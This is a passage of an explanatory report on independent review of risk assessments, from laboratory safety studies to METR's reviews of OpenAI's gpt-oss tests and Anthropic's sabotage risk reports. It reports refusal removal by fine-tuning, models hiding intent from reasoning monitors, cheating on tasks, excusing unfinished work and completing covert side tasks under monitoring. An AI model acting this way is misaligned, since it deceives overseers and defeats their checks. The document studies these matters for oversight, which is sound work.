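The department had also treated every event as independent. If two safety barriers each fail once in 100 uses and their failures are unrelated, both fail together once in 10,000 uses. But if the same power cut or tired worker can disable both, they could fail together as often as once in 100 uses.

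The committee thought the department had also made errors in the other direction. It had greatly overestimated the danger from earthquakes and tornadoes, partly because it had ignored how strong the building would be. The department put the risk from everyday operations at about a twentieth of the risk from natural hazards, which leaves a chance of roughly one in a million per year that any human action or equipment failure would let the virus out. But foot-and-mouth virus had escaped from a British laboratory as recently as 2007.

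The committee praised the revision for being more transparent and quantitative than the original and for using "more conventional risk assessment methods". The department had dealt with many of the first committee's criticisms, so the revision would have scored well on a count of resolved issues. But the committee still judged that the assessment underestimated the risk overall and was too weak a basis for judging the laboratory's safety.

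This does not prove that the revision was less accurate than the original. Too few comparable laboratories exist to test either figure, and the committee did not give one of its own. If the two figures covered the same event, and accuracy is measured by the ratio between the estimate and the truth, the 2012 figure would be more accurate whenever the true chance over 50 years was below about 2.8%, even if it was still much too low. The committee did show that the department had not justified its confidence in such a small number.

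Congress had made the money depend on a completed review, whether or not it was favourable. The government later built the laboratory.

### Boston University and the reactor study

In 2007, Boston University was building a laboratory in a densely populated part of Boston for work on some of the most dangerous human viruses. The National Institutes of Health, the federal agency funding much of it, drafted a risk assessment that compared the site with less crowded places. Massachusetts asked the National Research Council to review the draft. The council's committee found that the analysis was not "sound and credible", that the agency had not properly developed worst-case scenarios, and that the draft did not contain enough information to compare the sites.

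The agency started again, and this time a council committee advised it during the work. In 2010 the committee still would not endorse the sample analyses it saw. The final assessment, in 2012, covered 13 pathogens. Years of criticism had changed the evidence and reasoning far more than the conclusion, which was again that the risk to the public was very low.

In 1975 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published WASH-1400, a study of how likely serious reactor accidents were and how many people they might kill. Outsiders had commented on a draft, but the most searching review came after publication. In 1977 the commission appointed a full review group led by the physicist Harold Lewis, and the group reported in 1978. It approved of the basic method, which traced the chains of failures that could lead to an accident. It could not tell whether the accident probabilities were too high or too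 low, but it concluded that the study had "greatly understated" their uncertainty. It also found that the executive summary described the report badly and had lent itself to misuse.

In January 1979 the commission withdrew its endorsement of the summary and agreed that the earlier peer review had been inadequate. By then people had been citing the summary in arguments about nuclear power for more than three years. The Lewis group had also warned that regulators were paying too little attention to small leaks and human error, both of which contributed to the accident at Three Mile Island that March.

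### From journals and laboratories to AI

The 30% catch rate from the journal trials is a poor estimate for reviewers of AI assessments, who differ from journal reviewers in ways that could raise or lower it. The most obvious difference is that they often have only weeks, which is short for a complicated report but far more than two hours. No trial described here tested how much the extra time helps. In the study by Brierley and colleagues, COVID-19 papers took a median of 19 days to go from preprint to journal, against 101 days for other papers, and their conclusions changed more often. Papers written in a hurry probably had more to correct, so this difference is weak evidence for quick review.

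The errors reviewers can catch also depend on what they are allowed to see. Journal reviewers rarely see raw data, and researchers planted their errors in the text, where a careful reader had a chance of finding them. Some of the worst mistakes in AI testing can't be detected from the text. If a model refuses to answer and the scoring program treats the refusal as not knowing the answer, the report will show only a low score. A reviewer who can read the test transcripts may notice this in minutes, but one who has only the draft will probably never find it.

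AI reviewers also have fewer agreed rules to apply. Medical researchers have known for decades how a trial should assign patients, and biased randomisation was the error that the *BMJ*'s reviewers caught most often. The council's committee could call its demands on the Kansas assessment "customary and attainable" because risk analysis was a mature discipline. Testers of AI models have no comparable consensus on how much elicitation is enough, or on what a model's virology score means for what a beginner could do in a laboratory. More of their errors are therefore likely to be subtle, and adding reviewers with the same background does little to catch subtle errors. The Spanish trial suggests adding a different kind of specialist, which for AI might be a statistician or someone who has run laboratory training for beginners.

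Journal editors can refuse to publish a paper, and Congress could withhold construction money. A company that commissions a review of its own risk report usually faces neither threat, so it may be freer than a journal author to ignore good criticism. It also has less reason to accept bad criticism just to get published.

Reviewers also need to see what the developer does with their comments. If the council had stopped after its first report on the Kansas laboratory, the department could have published its figure of 0.11% and truthfully said that it had revised its assessment after independent expert review.

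## What changed when outside experts reviewed OpenAI's gpt-oss tests?

In August 2025, OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b as open-weight models, which anyone can download, run on their own computers and train further. METR, SecureBio and the computer scientist Daniel Kang had reviewed OpenAI's method for testing what an attacker could turn the larger model into. METR and OpenAI each published an account of how the recommendations were handled, so outsiders can trace some of the criticisms through to the final text.

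A mistake in this assessment would have been hard to undo. When a model runs on OpenAI's servers, the company can add safeguards later or cut off a user. OpenAI acknowledges in its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) that it can do neither once the weights are public.

### Testing the model as an attacker might change it

The released model refuses harmful requests, but an attacker who has the weights can train the refusals away. To see how capable such an attacker could make gpt-oss-120b, OpenAI trained it to stop refusing and then trained it further in biology and in cybersecurity. OpenAI calls this malicious fine-tuning, and its researchers describe the work in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025). They assumed a skilled attacker who could spend a million dollars or more on computing but could not build a comparable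 model from scratch.

OpenAI wanted to know whether the altered model would reach the company's "High" threshold, which in biology means giving novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. OpenAI also asked whether the release would add much to what people could already do with other open models.

On OpenAI's own biology tests, the fine-tuned model scored one point higher than o3 on one test and lower on the others. In cybersecurity, the extra training helped little. The model still performed worse than o3, and no model completed any of the simulated network attacks without hints. OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below "High", and its internal Safety Advisory Group concluded that the fine-tuned gpt-oss was also below "High".

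This reasoning depends on the earlier judgement about o3 being right. OpenAI wrote in its April 2025 *o3 and o4 mini system card* that several biology tests showed its models "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices. If o3 was slightly past that threshold, a slightly weaker model might be too.

### What the reviewers saw

OpenAI gave the reviewers an early draft of the paper by Wallace and colleagues, and unpublished details about the training data and how it ran the tests. The reviewers also received transcripts of the tests and had one hour to question the researchers.

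The results in the draft came from a different model, o4-mini, which OpenAI had fine-tuned in the same way. According to METR, OpenAI ran the experiments on gpt-oss-120b in light of the reviewers' recommendations. When a review comes before the model to be released has been tested, nobody can shape the advice to fit that model's results, but reviewers also can't notice anything odd in them.

OpenAI also limited what the reviewers could recommend. Each recommendation had to concern catastrophic risk, propose either better elicitation or additional tests, and be feasible for OpenAI within 14 business days using data it could obtain. This excluded some of the most informative evidence, such as a controlled trial of whether beginners do better laboratory work with the model's help. Such a trial would bear directly on the "High" threshold, but nobody could recruit the beginners, run the trial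 and analyse the results in that time.

METR did not assess the model's overall capabilities or judge whether OpenAI should release the weights. It did point out a scenario it had not been asked to consider, in which a biology start-up extensively retrains the model for its own purposes and then publishes the improved version. An attacker could then benefit from far more work than they could have paid for.

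### Eleven of 22 recommendations

The reviewers made 22 recommendations, and OpenAI reports acting on 11 of them: nine of the 12 that reviewers had marked as highly urgent and two of the other ten.

METR made 17 of the 22 and marked six of them as urgent. The last column of this table is an inference from what each change involved.

| METR's urgent recommendation | What OpenAI did | Likely effect on how dangerous the models looked |
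|---|---|---|
| Check the reliability of ProtocolQA, a test of finding errors in laboratory protocols | Fixed faults in the test and reran all models | Less dangerous |
| Train the model on tasks closer to ProtocolQA | Added protocols containing deliberate errors | More dangerous, if it worked |
| Show how scores change with more computing during the test | Published plots | More dangerous, if extra computing helped |
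| Separate refusals from lack of ability | Reported results for a version trained not to refuse | More dangerous, if refusals had hidden ability |
| State the resources of the assumed attacker | Described them in the paper | None |
| Give clear criteria for "High" and justify them | Explained why it used ProtocolQA, but did not publish the criteria | None |

Three of the six recommendations aimed to raise the model's scores. The extra training data was aimed at a weakness Wallace and colleagues had found in early experiments, which was that the model fell furthest short of experts at debugging protocols. It still fell short after the extra training. On a biology test of hands-on knowledge, having the model answer repeatedly and taking the most common answer did not help either. A low score is more convincing after testers have tried these methods, so the review probably gave OpenAI better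 grounds for its confidence even where it didn't change the conclusion.

METR counts eight of its 17 recommendations as implemented, while OpenAI counted nine. They disagree about the request for clear criteria, which METR considers only partly met. By METR's count, OpenAI was also more willing to improve existing tests than to add new ones, implementing five of the seven recommendations on elicitation but only two of the six on additional tests. The 14-day limit may explain some of this difference, but new tests are the most likely way to find a danger that the existing ones miss.

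Even the totals are not quite consistent. If METR made 17 of the 22 recommendations, the other reviewers made five. But if METR marked six of the 12 urgent ones, the others must have marked six, one more than they made. A single overlapping recommendation could explain this, if another reviewer considered it urgent, METR did not, and OpenAI counted it once. Neither organisation has explained the difference. It hardly matters here, but it is a reason not to read much into whether a company adopted 50% or 55% of what reviewers proposed.

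### What OpenAI refused

In an appendix to the model card, OpenAI explains why it rejected three urgent recommendations. METR considers all six of its own urgent requests at least partly met, so it was presumably SecureBio or Kang who considered these three urgent.

One reviewer wanted OpenAI to let the model make several attempts at every task and keep the best one. OpenAI replied that it had partly tried this elsewhere and expected to gain little from repeating all the tests. The cybersecurity results support that expectation, since none of the additional methods tried there raised scores by more than four percentage points. But Wallace and colleagues list a version of this technique among the methods that might have improved performance, so its effect in biology remains partly unknown.

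Another recommendation was to drop ProtocolQA from the threshold decision because it covers real laboratory troubleshooting imperfectly. OpenAI kept it, saying that it measured something the other tests did not and that wider changes to the criteria were out of scope for this release. METR had made a milder request, asking OpenAI to justify using the test. A company can't satisfy every reviewer when they want different things, so rejecting some recommendations isn't evidence of a bad process.

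The last of the three concerned attackers who might use a stronger closed model, such as one behind ChatGPT, and turn to gpt-oss only when the closed model refuses. A reviewer asked OpenAI to measure how much gpt-oss would help in such cases. OpenAI answered that its tests mostly use harmless stand-ins for dangerous tasks, which closed models already answer, so the comparison would reveal little about real malicious requests. The objection is fair, but it also means the assessment left the reviewer's question largely unanswered.

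OpenAI rejected eight further recommendations without giving reasons in the model card. It later wrote that it had provided reasons for the recommendations it did not adopt, and METR confirms receiving them, but only three are public.

Some accepted changes are easier to find than others. OpenAI says it replaced an outdated version of SecureBio's virology test with the latest, harder one. The new results are in the paper by Wallace and colleagues, and OpenAI's *GPT-5* system card, from the same month, also uses the harder version on SecureBio's recommendation. The results section of the gpt-oss card still gives the test's human average as 40%, the figure for the easier format.

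### The ProtocolQA correction

ProtocolQA matters because o3 had already come close to the threshold. METR explains that o3 had beaten the expert baselines on all of OpenAI's four biology tests except ProtocolQA. A model that passed it too would have been much harder to describe as below expert level.

OpenAI's version has 108 questions. Each describes a published laboratory protocol that contains a serious error, along with the failed result. The model must explain how to fix the procedure. Nineteen scientists with PhDs took the test for comparison, and their median score was 42%. OpenAI also uses a higher "consensus" baseline of 54%.

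In April 2025, a version of o3 that could browse the web and did not refuse requests scored 43%. It beat the median expert by about one question, while every other model scored below the median expert. But a model with web access can sometimes find the original protocol or the answers online and score well without working out what went wrong, which testers call contamination.

OpenAI blocked websites that could give the answers away, used a classifier to flag cheating, and had people check the flagged cases. In its July system card for ChatGPT agent, OpenAI reported that o3's score had dropped after "further decontamination efforts" and that every model now scored below the median expert. A chart by Wallace and colleagues shows o3 at about 39% and the fine-tuned gpt-oss at about 28%.

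The correction made the test more accurate, and it also made the models look less dangerous. Someone who judged reviewers only by whether they made a report more alarming would count this as a failure. Another OpenAI test, TroubleshootingBench, provides some independent support for the lower scores. It was built from 52 protocols that scientists had used themselves and that were not available online, so a model can't look up the answers. Every model scored below 36.4%, the 80th percentile among 12 experts.

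The corrected score might still understate what a person could achieve with the model and the open web together, because OpenAI blocked a large public collection of laboratory protocols that a real attacker could consult. Blocking it does give a better measure of the model's own troubleshooting skill.

It is also unclear how much the reviewers influenced these changes. METR lists the correction as OpenAI's response to its recommendation, but OpenAI had already reported the lower o3 score on 17 July, almost three weeks before it published the gpt-oss card. OpenAI may have acted quickly on the reviewers' advice, or it may have been fixing the problem anyway. It also counts a new protocol test among the changes it made after the review, but that work had probably begun earlier, because recruiting scientists to write protocols and 12 more to take the test would be difficult in 14 business days.

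The correction seems to have made little difference to the verdict on gpt-oss. The fine-tuned model scored 28%, 14 points below the median expert, and that gap was far larger than the change in o3's score. The correction mattered more for o3, which OpenAI was using for comparison.

### The criteria that OpenAI kept private

o3 had scored 43%, above one expert baseline and below the other, so whether it counted as passing depended on which baseline OpenAI used. METR had asked for clear criteria for calling a model "High", such as which expert scores the model would have to exceed, and a justification for them.

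OpenAI replied that it decides through a "holistic process" that considers test results, threat models, safeguards and other factors. It did explain that ProtocolQA measured the ability to detect errors, which its other tests could not measure. In its appendix, OpenAI lists this recommendation among those it implemented.

METR raised the matter again after the paper came out. OpenAI then said that it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology and chemistry, meaning it had fixed them before running the tests. It did not share the thresholds, its reasons for them, or how it had registered them. Undisclosed thresholds are better than none, because staff who commit to a number in advance will find it harder to explain away a bad result. But outsiders cannot tell whether the thresholds were sensible or whether OpenAI kept to them.

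METR would prefer developers to publish their thresholds and not change them for each new model. Because new tests sometimes require changes, it suggests that developers could regularly show updated thresholds to the public or outside reviewers before running any evaluation that depends on them. This would take little work compared with designing a new biology test, and it would have fitted within 14 business days.

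METR had asked only that OpenAI state the criteria clearly, and judging whether they were valid was outside METR's remit. The reviewers could therefore help OpenAI measure the model's score more accurately without knowing which score would have changed the decision.

OpenAI said its improvements included clearer expert baselines, but published descriptions of one baseline still differ. OpenAI describes the 54% figure in its model card as a consensus of experts, while Wallace and colleagues describe it as the score of an expert at the 80th percentile.

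### What METR could publish

METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement and had to submit its account to OpenAI for review and approval. METR says the review did not change its conclusions but did lead to one material edit. Its discussion of OpenAI's response on the criteria had originally described differences between the early draft and the published paper. OpenAI asked METR to remove that description because OpenAI treats the content of unreleased drafts as confidential.

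OpenAI had an ordinary reason for the request, since companies often keep drafts private and this one contained unpublished research. But comparing the two versions is one of the best ways to see what a review changed, and this comparison concerned the one urgent recommendation that METR considers unfinished. METR disclosed that it removed something, but readers can't tell whether the earlier wording was clearer, vaguer or just different.

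The contract excerpts that OpenAI published in November 2025 contain similar terms. Outside assessors may publish non-commercial research if they leave out confidential information and get OpenAI's written approval first. OpenAI says its review is meant to protect confidentiality and check facts. A year later it agreed with Apollo Research not to request redactions simply because a finding was unfavourable, according to thezvi in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. METR mentions no such protection in its account of the gpt-oss review.

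### The verdict that no reviewer published

Besides reviewing the method, SecureBio tested gpt-oss-120b. According to OpenAI's summary, SecureBio found that the fine-tuned model generally did better than DeepSeek R1-0528, then the most capable open model available for comparison, but was less reliable and had less depth than o3. Wallace and colleagues say that on four automated tests SecureBio and OpenAI ran together, the fine-tuned model performed about as well as o3 on average, and three to five points better than the DeepSeek model with web browsing.

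Two new open models, Qwen 3 Thinking and Kimi K2, came out after SecureBio had finished. OpenAI did its own comparison of them with gpt-oss and concluded that releasing gpt-oss would not significantly advance what open models could do in biology. That may well be right, since OpenAI had not fine-tuned its competitors' models and so was probably underestimating them. But this part of the case for release became more reassuring because competitors had released stronger models, and it relied on comparisons that SecureBio had not made.

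Neither OpenAI nor METR published what the reviewers thought of the overall conclusion. The reviewers may have been satisfied with the improved tests but still doubted that such tests could show the model was below "High". Written questions about failed experiments measure only part of what a novice would need in a laboratory, and better elicitation does not change that. Readers who learn that outside experts reviewed the work could easily assume the experts agreed with the result.

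Wallace and colleagues write in the published paper, which the reviewers had read in draft, that they do not aim to make a final determination of the risk. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, which received METR's recommendations, made the capability determination. It used criteria that METR had asked to see but OpenAI had not shared.

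## How did METR's first two reviews change Anthropic's risk reports?

OpenAI asked METR to comment on its gpt-oss tests but not on whether the model was safe to release. Anthropic asked for more when it gave METR two risk reports, one on Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 and another on Claude Opus 4.6, and METR stated publicly whether it agreed with their conclusions. METR agreed both times that the risk was very low, and Anthropic revised both reports after METR's comments. METR published reviews of both the original and revised versions of the second report, so readers can follow that revision unusually closely.

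### What Anthropic claimed about Opus 4

Both reports concern sabotage, meaning harmful action that a model takes on its own initiative inside an organisation that uses it. For example, a model might spoil safety research or hide flaws in software it writes. The reports do not cover misuse by people, such as a beginner who wants to make a virus. Anthropic (2025) concluded that the risk of Opus 4 contributing to a later catastrophe through sabotage was "very low, but not completely negligible".

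Three claims supported this conclusion:

- Opus 4 is unreliable at very complex tasks, especially those that need more than tens of minutes of independent work.
- On complex tasks it cannot reliably hide its reasoning or cover its tracks, even when told to.
- It is unlikely to have dangerous goals that stay the same from one interaction to the next.

A model that often makes mistakes and tends to write down what it is doing would probably give itself away before it did serious harm, so fairly simple monitoring might be enough. Anthropic applied this reasoning to nine ways sabotage could set up a catastrophe. Bowman's *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case* (2025) reports that the work took six months and required information from hundreds of people.

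Anthropic called the report a pilot. Opus 4 had not reached the capability threshold at which company policy would require such a report, so the company could admit a weakness without having to delay a product. METR reviewed the report before Anthropic published it, but both models were already in public use, so the review came too late to affect either release.

### What METR saw and how it graded the report

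METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) describes the review process in an appendix. On 20 August 2025, Anthropic gave a small METR team the full draft, along with the public version, which left out some passages for safety or commercial reasons. METR also received a draft review by an internal Anthropic team, sample data from earlier tests of the model's behaviour, and the internal evidence that Opus 4 was below the threshold. Anthropic also let METR talk to Apollo Research, which had tested an early version of the model.

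METR then asked for more detail on several points, and Anthropic answered in writing and in calls. METR could not verify some of the answers, including Anthropic's estimate of how much more computing power, adjusted for better algorithms, had gone into Opus 4 than into its predecessors. That estimate mattered for judging how far the model's abilities might have jumped.

METR thought the cuts in the public version were reasonable, but it asked Anthropic to summarise the removed material on the differences between its models, because METR's judgement depended on that material. The final report includes that summary.

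METR graded each issue it raised by how much it could affect the report's main conclusion. A minor issue is very unlikely to change that conclusion. A significant issue casts meaningful doubt on a supporting claim but does not overturn the conclusion, and a critical issue would probably affect the conclusion. METR also recorded whether each issue concerned the quality of the reasoning or a lack of information. It listed no critical issues in either report.

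Under this scheme, METR can find any number of significant issues in a report and still agree with it, because METR classes an issue as significant only if it would not overturn the conclusion. Several such issues could still matter together, as small doubts did in the seven-part safety case on cyberattacks. METR also gave an overall verdict, but it did not say how it had combined the separate issues.

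An earlier version of the pilot review listed 17 minor and six significant issues. The published version lists nine minor and three significant ones. Some of those 12 were new, so more than 11 of the original 23 must have been left out. METR did not publish the earlier version or say what the missing issues were.

Anthropic did not accept all of METR's criticisms. For instance, the draft said that people can easily trick Opus 4 into ignoring its instructions, and took this as a sign that the model is unreliable at complex work. METR replied that this was barely any evidence, since a capable model can be gullible too. The argument is still in the final report. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) say in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* that they largely agree with the reviews but do not endorse every concern, and that more time might have settled some of the disagreements.

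### The answer that turned out to be wrong

The clearest gain in accuracy from either review concerned how Anthropic had trained Opus 4. The model can write out its reasoning before it answers, and people or software can check this text for signs of harmful intent. This check only works if training has not taught the model to leave such signs out.

Suppose a model writes "I can't solve this, so I'll fake the result" during training and gets a lower score because of that sentence. It may learn not to fake results, or it may learn to fake them without writing the sentence, so that anyone reading its reasoning will find nothing wrong. The more a developer has penalized such sentences in training, the less it can conclude from their absence.

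METR asked Anthropic to confirm that it had not penalised the model for reasoning about deception, cheating or similar behaviour. Anthropic first indicated that training had put negligible pressure on the model's written reasoning. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated further, found evidence that the pressure may not have been negligible, and revised several parts of the report.

In the final text, Anthropic acknowledges that training "did apply some optimization pressure", which probably discouraged Opus 4 and the earlier Claude Sonnet 3.7 from revealing harmful information in their reasoning. It blames "internal miscommunications" that became clear only when METR asked its questions.

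This is better evidence for outside review than the correction to ProtocolQA in OpenAI's gpt-oss tests, which OpenAI might have made anyway. Anthropic itself credits METR with exposing the mistake. Anthropic's correction also concerned a fact about training, so its value doesn't depend on agreeing with METR's outlook. Nobody could have found the error just by reading the draft carefully, because only Anthropic's staff could look up the relevant fact.

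The corrected report was less reassuring than the draft on this point. It supported one of METR's three remaining significant issues, that Opus 4 might keep misaligned goals out of its reasoning by habit. Anthropic had argued that a model would need to plan such concealment and that this planning would be visible. METR answered that training could instil the habit without the model planning anything. If so, the model could also learn to recognise tests and behave well in them without writing that it had noticed, which would weaken Anthropic's evidence that the model had no dangerous goals.

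METR therefore only "mostly" agreed with the second and third of Anthropic's claims. This slightly lowered METR's confidence in the overall conclusion, but it still considered serious sabotage unlikely because of the model's limited abilities and people's experience with earlier models. The review made the facts and reasoning more accurate but did not change the conclusion.

Anthropic wrote that it had moved away from this sort of training for two later models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5, and that working with METR had helped speed up some of the changes.

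### A checklist and one interview

The question about training came from what METR calls an assurance checklist, a list of ten assumptions that it wanted Anthropic to confirm or deny, with a brief explanation for each. METR had used a similar list when it evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5. Among other things, it asked Anthropic to confirm that:

- nobody had trained the model in a way that would quietly reduce its measured abilities;
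- the model had no unusual features, relevant to the risk, that METR did not know about;
- staff had not seen the model deliberately perform badly in tests at any point in training;
- METR had received everything that researchers would consider essential for judging how dangerous the model's independent abilities might be.

In an ordinary review, a reviewer can criticise what a report contains but may never learn what its authors left out or did not know. A checklist helps because the company has to answer direct questions. Someone then has to find out the answers, and hiding something would require a false statement, which colleagues could notice. Partly for this reason, METR asked Anthropic to let its employees see the answers. The public cannot see them, and METR did not disclose which assumptions Anthropic had confirmed.

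(METR also asked whether any employee had raised a formal complaint about the report or the documents it relied on. Anthropic replied that it had received no reports of breaches of its safety policy related to sabotage.)

METR planned to check the answers through private interviews with employees who had not seen them. Anthropic asked for volunteers on its internal messaging system and allowed METR to contact other staff. By the time METR finished its review, it had interviewed one person and noticed no substantial inconsistencies between that person's beliefs and the company's answers.

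Interviewing several employees is more likely to expose an error than interviewing one. Suppose, for illustration, that one in five of the relevant employees knew that an answer was wrong and would say so. Interviewing one of them at random would have a 20% chance of exposing the error, while interviewing ten would have about an 89% chance. The mistake about training pressure shows why the extra interviews would be worth the effort. It arose because information had not been shared properly within the company, and people who worked on different parts of the training might have described it differently.

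### The Opus 4.6 report

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.6 records that the company published its risk report on 10 February 2026, shortly after the model's launch. METR began its official review the next day. The public could therefore read the report before METR had assessed it, and METR's comments could improve only a later version.

METR received Anthropic's sabotage risk report on 11 February, sent Anthropic a draft review on 25 February, and received a revised report on 3 March. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) covers the February version, and an updated review covers the March revision. In a notice accompanying the two reviews, METR (2026) recommends that readers use the first review and says it expects Anthropic to update the public report to match the revision's content.

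Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* again concluded that the risk was "very low but not negligible", but the argument had changed. Anthropic could no longer rely on the model failing at tasks longer than tens of minutes, since Opus 4.6 could do a wide range of work that would take a human specialist hours, though not always reliably. The report instead argued that Anthropic's training methods were relatively unlikely to produce a model with consistent dangerous goals, that tests had found no evidence of such goals in Opus 4.6, and that the model was very unlikely to be able to hide them from those tests. It also argued that limits on the model's unseen reasoning and long-term planning would make ambitious sabotage very difficult under the existing safeguards.

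METR received the full report, including five passages missing from the public version, and a draft of Anthropic's internal review. Anthropic also answered more than two dozen questions. METR mentions no assurance checklist or staff interviews this time. It had some evidence of its own, from measuring how long a task Opus 4.6 could complete and from early results of tests it was still developing.

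| | Opus 4 and 4.1 | Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| METR's official review began | 20 August 2025 | 11 February 2026 |
| Anthropic published its report | 28 October 2025 | 10 February 2026 |
| Issues before revision | 6 significant, 17 minor | 8 significant, 15 minor |
| Issues after revision | 3 significant, 9 minor | 6 significant, 9 minor |
| METR's view of the main conclusion | Agree | Agree |
| METR's least favourable verdict on a supporting claim | Mostly agree | Uncertain |

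METR reports that the Opus 4.6 revision removed two significant and six minor issues, but it doesn't give totals. The totals here come from counting the entries in its two reviews. After the revision, METR changed only one verdict, from mostly agreeing to agreeing that Anthropic's training methods were unlikely to produce dangerous goals.

### Why some objections disappeared

METR lists the issues it removed but doesn't quote Anthropic's new wording, so readers must partly infer how each was settled. Most seem to have needed only clearer or more modest text.

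One of the two significant issues was where a model's dangerous goals might come from. Anthropic had focused on reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a program scores the model's attempts and the model learns to score higher. METR objected that such goals could also come from the text a model first learns from, or from later training on example answers. In its February summary, METR complained that Anthropic had implicitly ruled these sources out. The March summary does not include this complaint, presumably because Anthropic had stopped implying it. That would make the reasoning sounder, but it would not add evidence that the other sources are harmless.

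The other significant issue was that Anthropic never clearly specified in the report which abilities a model would need for sabotage. METR wanted claims that a test could prove wrong. METR dropped this objection in March, but in its summary it still criticises a "relative lack of falsifiable predictions" about what long tasks Opus 4.6 could complete. Anthropic seems to have clarified its standard without showing convincingly that the model fell short of it.

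METR raised a minor objection to Anthropic's statement that none of the model's known lapses included an apparent attempt to mislead someone reading its reasoning. METR had often seen Opus 4.6 excuse unfinished work, for instance by calling it "directionally correct", and thought this pointed to some tendency to mislead. The March review omits the objection but still lists these excuses among the model's clearly misaligned behaviour. METR had evidently not changed its mind about the model, so Anthropic had probably withdrawn or softened the statement. If it did, the report became more accurate and slightly less reassuring.

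Another objection, which METR counted separately, concerned Anthropic's test of whether the model could misbehave rarely enough to escape notice. Anthropic had said that the testers had not drawn out the model's full ability and that Anthropic had little confidence in the results. METR asked for the score and dropped the objection after Anthropic told it privately that the score was low. METR deleted the entry altogether after Anthropic added information to the revised report. Readers gained a fact they had lacked, although a low score is weak evidence when the testers distrust the test.

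Anthropic did not publish other answers it gave METR privately. METR had objected that Anthropic did not explain why Opus 4.6 refused fewer requests to help with AI safety research than earlier models had. Anthropic gave METR an explanation that satisfied it, but neither document includes that explanation.

In another case, METR downgraded an issue from significant to minor because of private evidence. Anthropic had used an earlier Claude model to score its reinforcement-learning tasks from 0 to 100 on whether they might encourage a model to seek power, and no task had scored above 18. METR learned that this scan had failed on 4% of the tasks and that people had looked over those separately. It also saw results from additional scans. The downgrade was based on evidence rather than a change of wording, but outsiders have to trust METR's judgement of that evidence.

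Private information from Anthropic did not always reassure METR. In one test, Opus 4.6 had to complete a hidden side task while appearing to do only its main job, and it succeeded 18% of the time when monitors could read its reasoning. Anthropic told METR that the experiments had methodological problems and that the true rate was probably lower. This made METR slightly less worried about this ability but slightly more worried that Anthropic's other experiments contained undetected errors.

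### The objections that remained

METR removed eight issues, all of which Anthropic could answer by rewriting the report rather than running new experiments. Anthropic had only six days between METR's draft review and the revised report, and most of the significant issues that remained would have taken longer. METR wanted Anthropic to find out how often the model recognised that it was being tested and how this affected its behaviour. It also wanted direct measurements of what the model could work out without writing down its reasoning. Similarly, OpenAI had improved existing tests for gpt-oss more readily than it added new ones.

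One significant issue remained, though it would have been easy to fix. The pilot report said its conclusion assumed that no other major AI developer was using Claude on a large scale, perhaps with weaker safeguards. The Opus 4.6 report left this condition out, so an improvement in one report evidently does not carry over to the next unless somebody checks. METR asked Anthropic to restore the condition, but it was still missing in March.

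METR was also inconsistent about which claims it challenged. In February, it objected that Anthropic had not explained why tampering with a later model's training data would "struggle to compete with ordinary training". The pilot report had contained almost the same sentence, but METR's published review of that report did not mention it.

METR seems to have missed a more serious problem. The February report stated that Anthropic did not train its models in ways that would directly encourage their reasoning to look any particular way. METR did not object to this in either version of its review. Two months later, Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), on the newer model Claude Mythos Preview, disclosed that a technical error had given the code that assigns rewards access to the model's written reasoning. The error affected about 8% of reinforcement-learning episodes for Mythos Preview.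 It also affected Opus 4.6, for which Anthropic gave no percentage. The February statement was therefore too strong, on a subject where METR had helped make corrections a few months earlier.

Asking the pilot's checklist question again might not have helped, because Anthropic's staff may not have known about the error, but looking at the training records probably would have. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* argues that inspecting 100 random examples of what the reward code received would probably have caught the problem in Mythos Preview. If 8% of episodes were affected, the chance that 100 random ones would include none of them is about 0.02%. The same check would almost certainly miss another error Redwood Research describes, which exposed Opus 4.6's reasoning in fewer than 0.01% of cases.

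Redwood Research credits METR and Anthropic with clearing up the original misunderstanding about Opus 4. It also notes that Anthropic's current risk reports do not depend much on the model's reasoning being honest, so their conclusions are less affected.

### Agreeing with the conclusion but not the argument

METR said it agreed with the Opus 4.6 report, but it had reservations. It was "uncertain" about the claim that the model could not hide dangerous goals from Anthropic's tests, and it thought the evidence in that part of the report, taken together, did not strongly support the claim. METR had seen misbehaviour that the tests had missed. For example, it found 19 attempts in which Opus 4.6 cheated on METR's own tasks, compared with five for Opus 4.5, although it checked the two models slightly differently.

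METR's other main objection was that the report did too little to show what the model could not do. Anthropic's case rested largely on a survey of 16 employees, some of whom had changed their answers after follow-up questions.

METR could still consistently agree with the conclusion, because a poorly argued conclusion can be true and a reviewer may have other grounds for believing it. METR disclosed one such ground, saying it would have been less confident if Opus 4.6 had not already been in public use for weeks "without major incidents or dramatic new capability demonstrations".

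This is reasonable evidence that the model doesn't misbehave often or crudely, because many people would have noticed. It is weaker evidence that the model isn't waiting for a good opportunity to misbehave. Anthropic acknowledges in its report that a misaligned model could do nothing noticeable for many months, though it considers this very unlikely. The report is also mainly about sabotage inside organisations such as Anthropic, where the model has access that ordinary customers never give it.

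A reviewer would not have had this evidence before the launch either. The pilot report had deliberately left out most of what Anthropic learned after releasing Opus 4, so that the same reasoning could apply to new models. When METR agreed in March, it was therefore not judging whether the evidence available at launch was good enough. A company that wanted outside experts to inform a release decision would have to ask them that question, which is harder.

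### What Anthropic could stop METR from publishing

METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement both times, and Anthropic checked METR's text before publication. In the pilot, they had an informal understanding that the check was meant to protect confidential information, not to approve METR's conclusions. Anthropic made no changes and agreed to link to the review. METR says the process did not alter its conclusions or tone.

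The terms for the second review gave Anthropic a new formal power to veto publication of the whole review, in addition to asking for redactions. METR explained that the process was still a pilot and that it wanted future agreements to allow only redactions. METR has since published another two-version review, which covers part of a later Anthropic report (METR (2026)).

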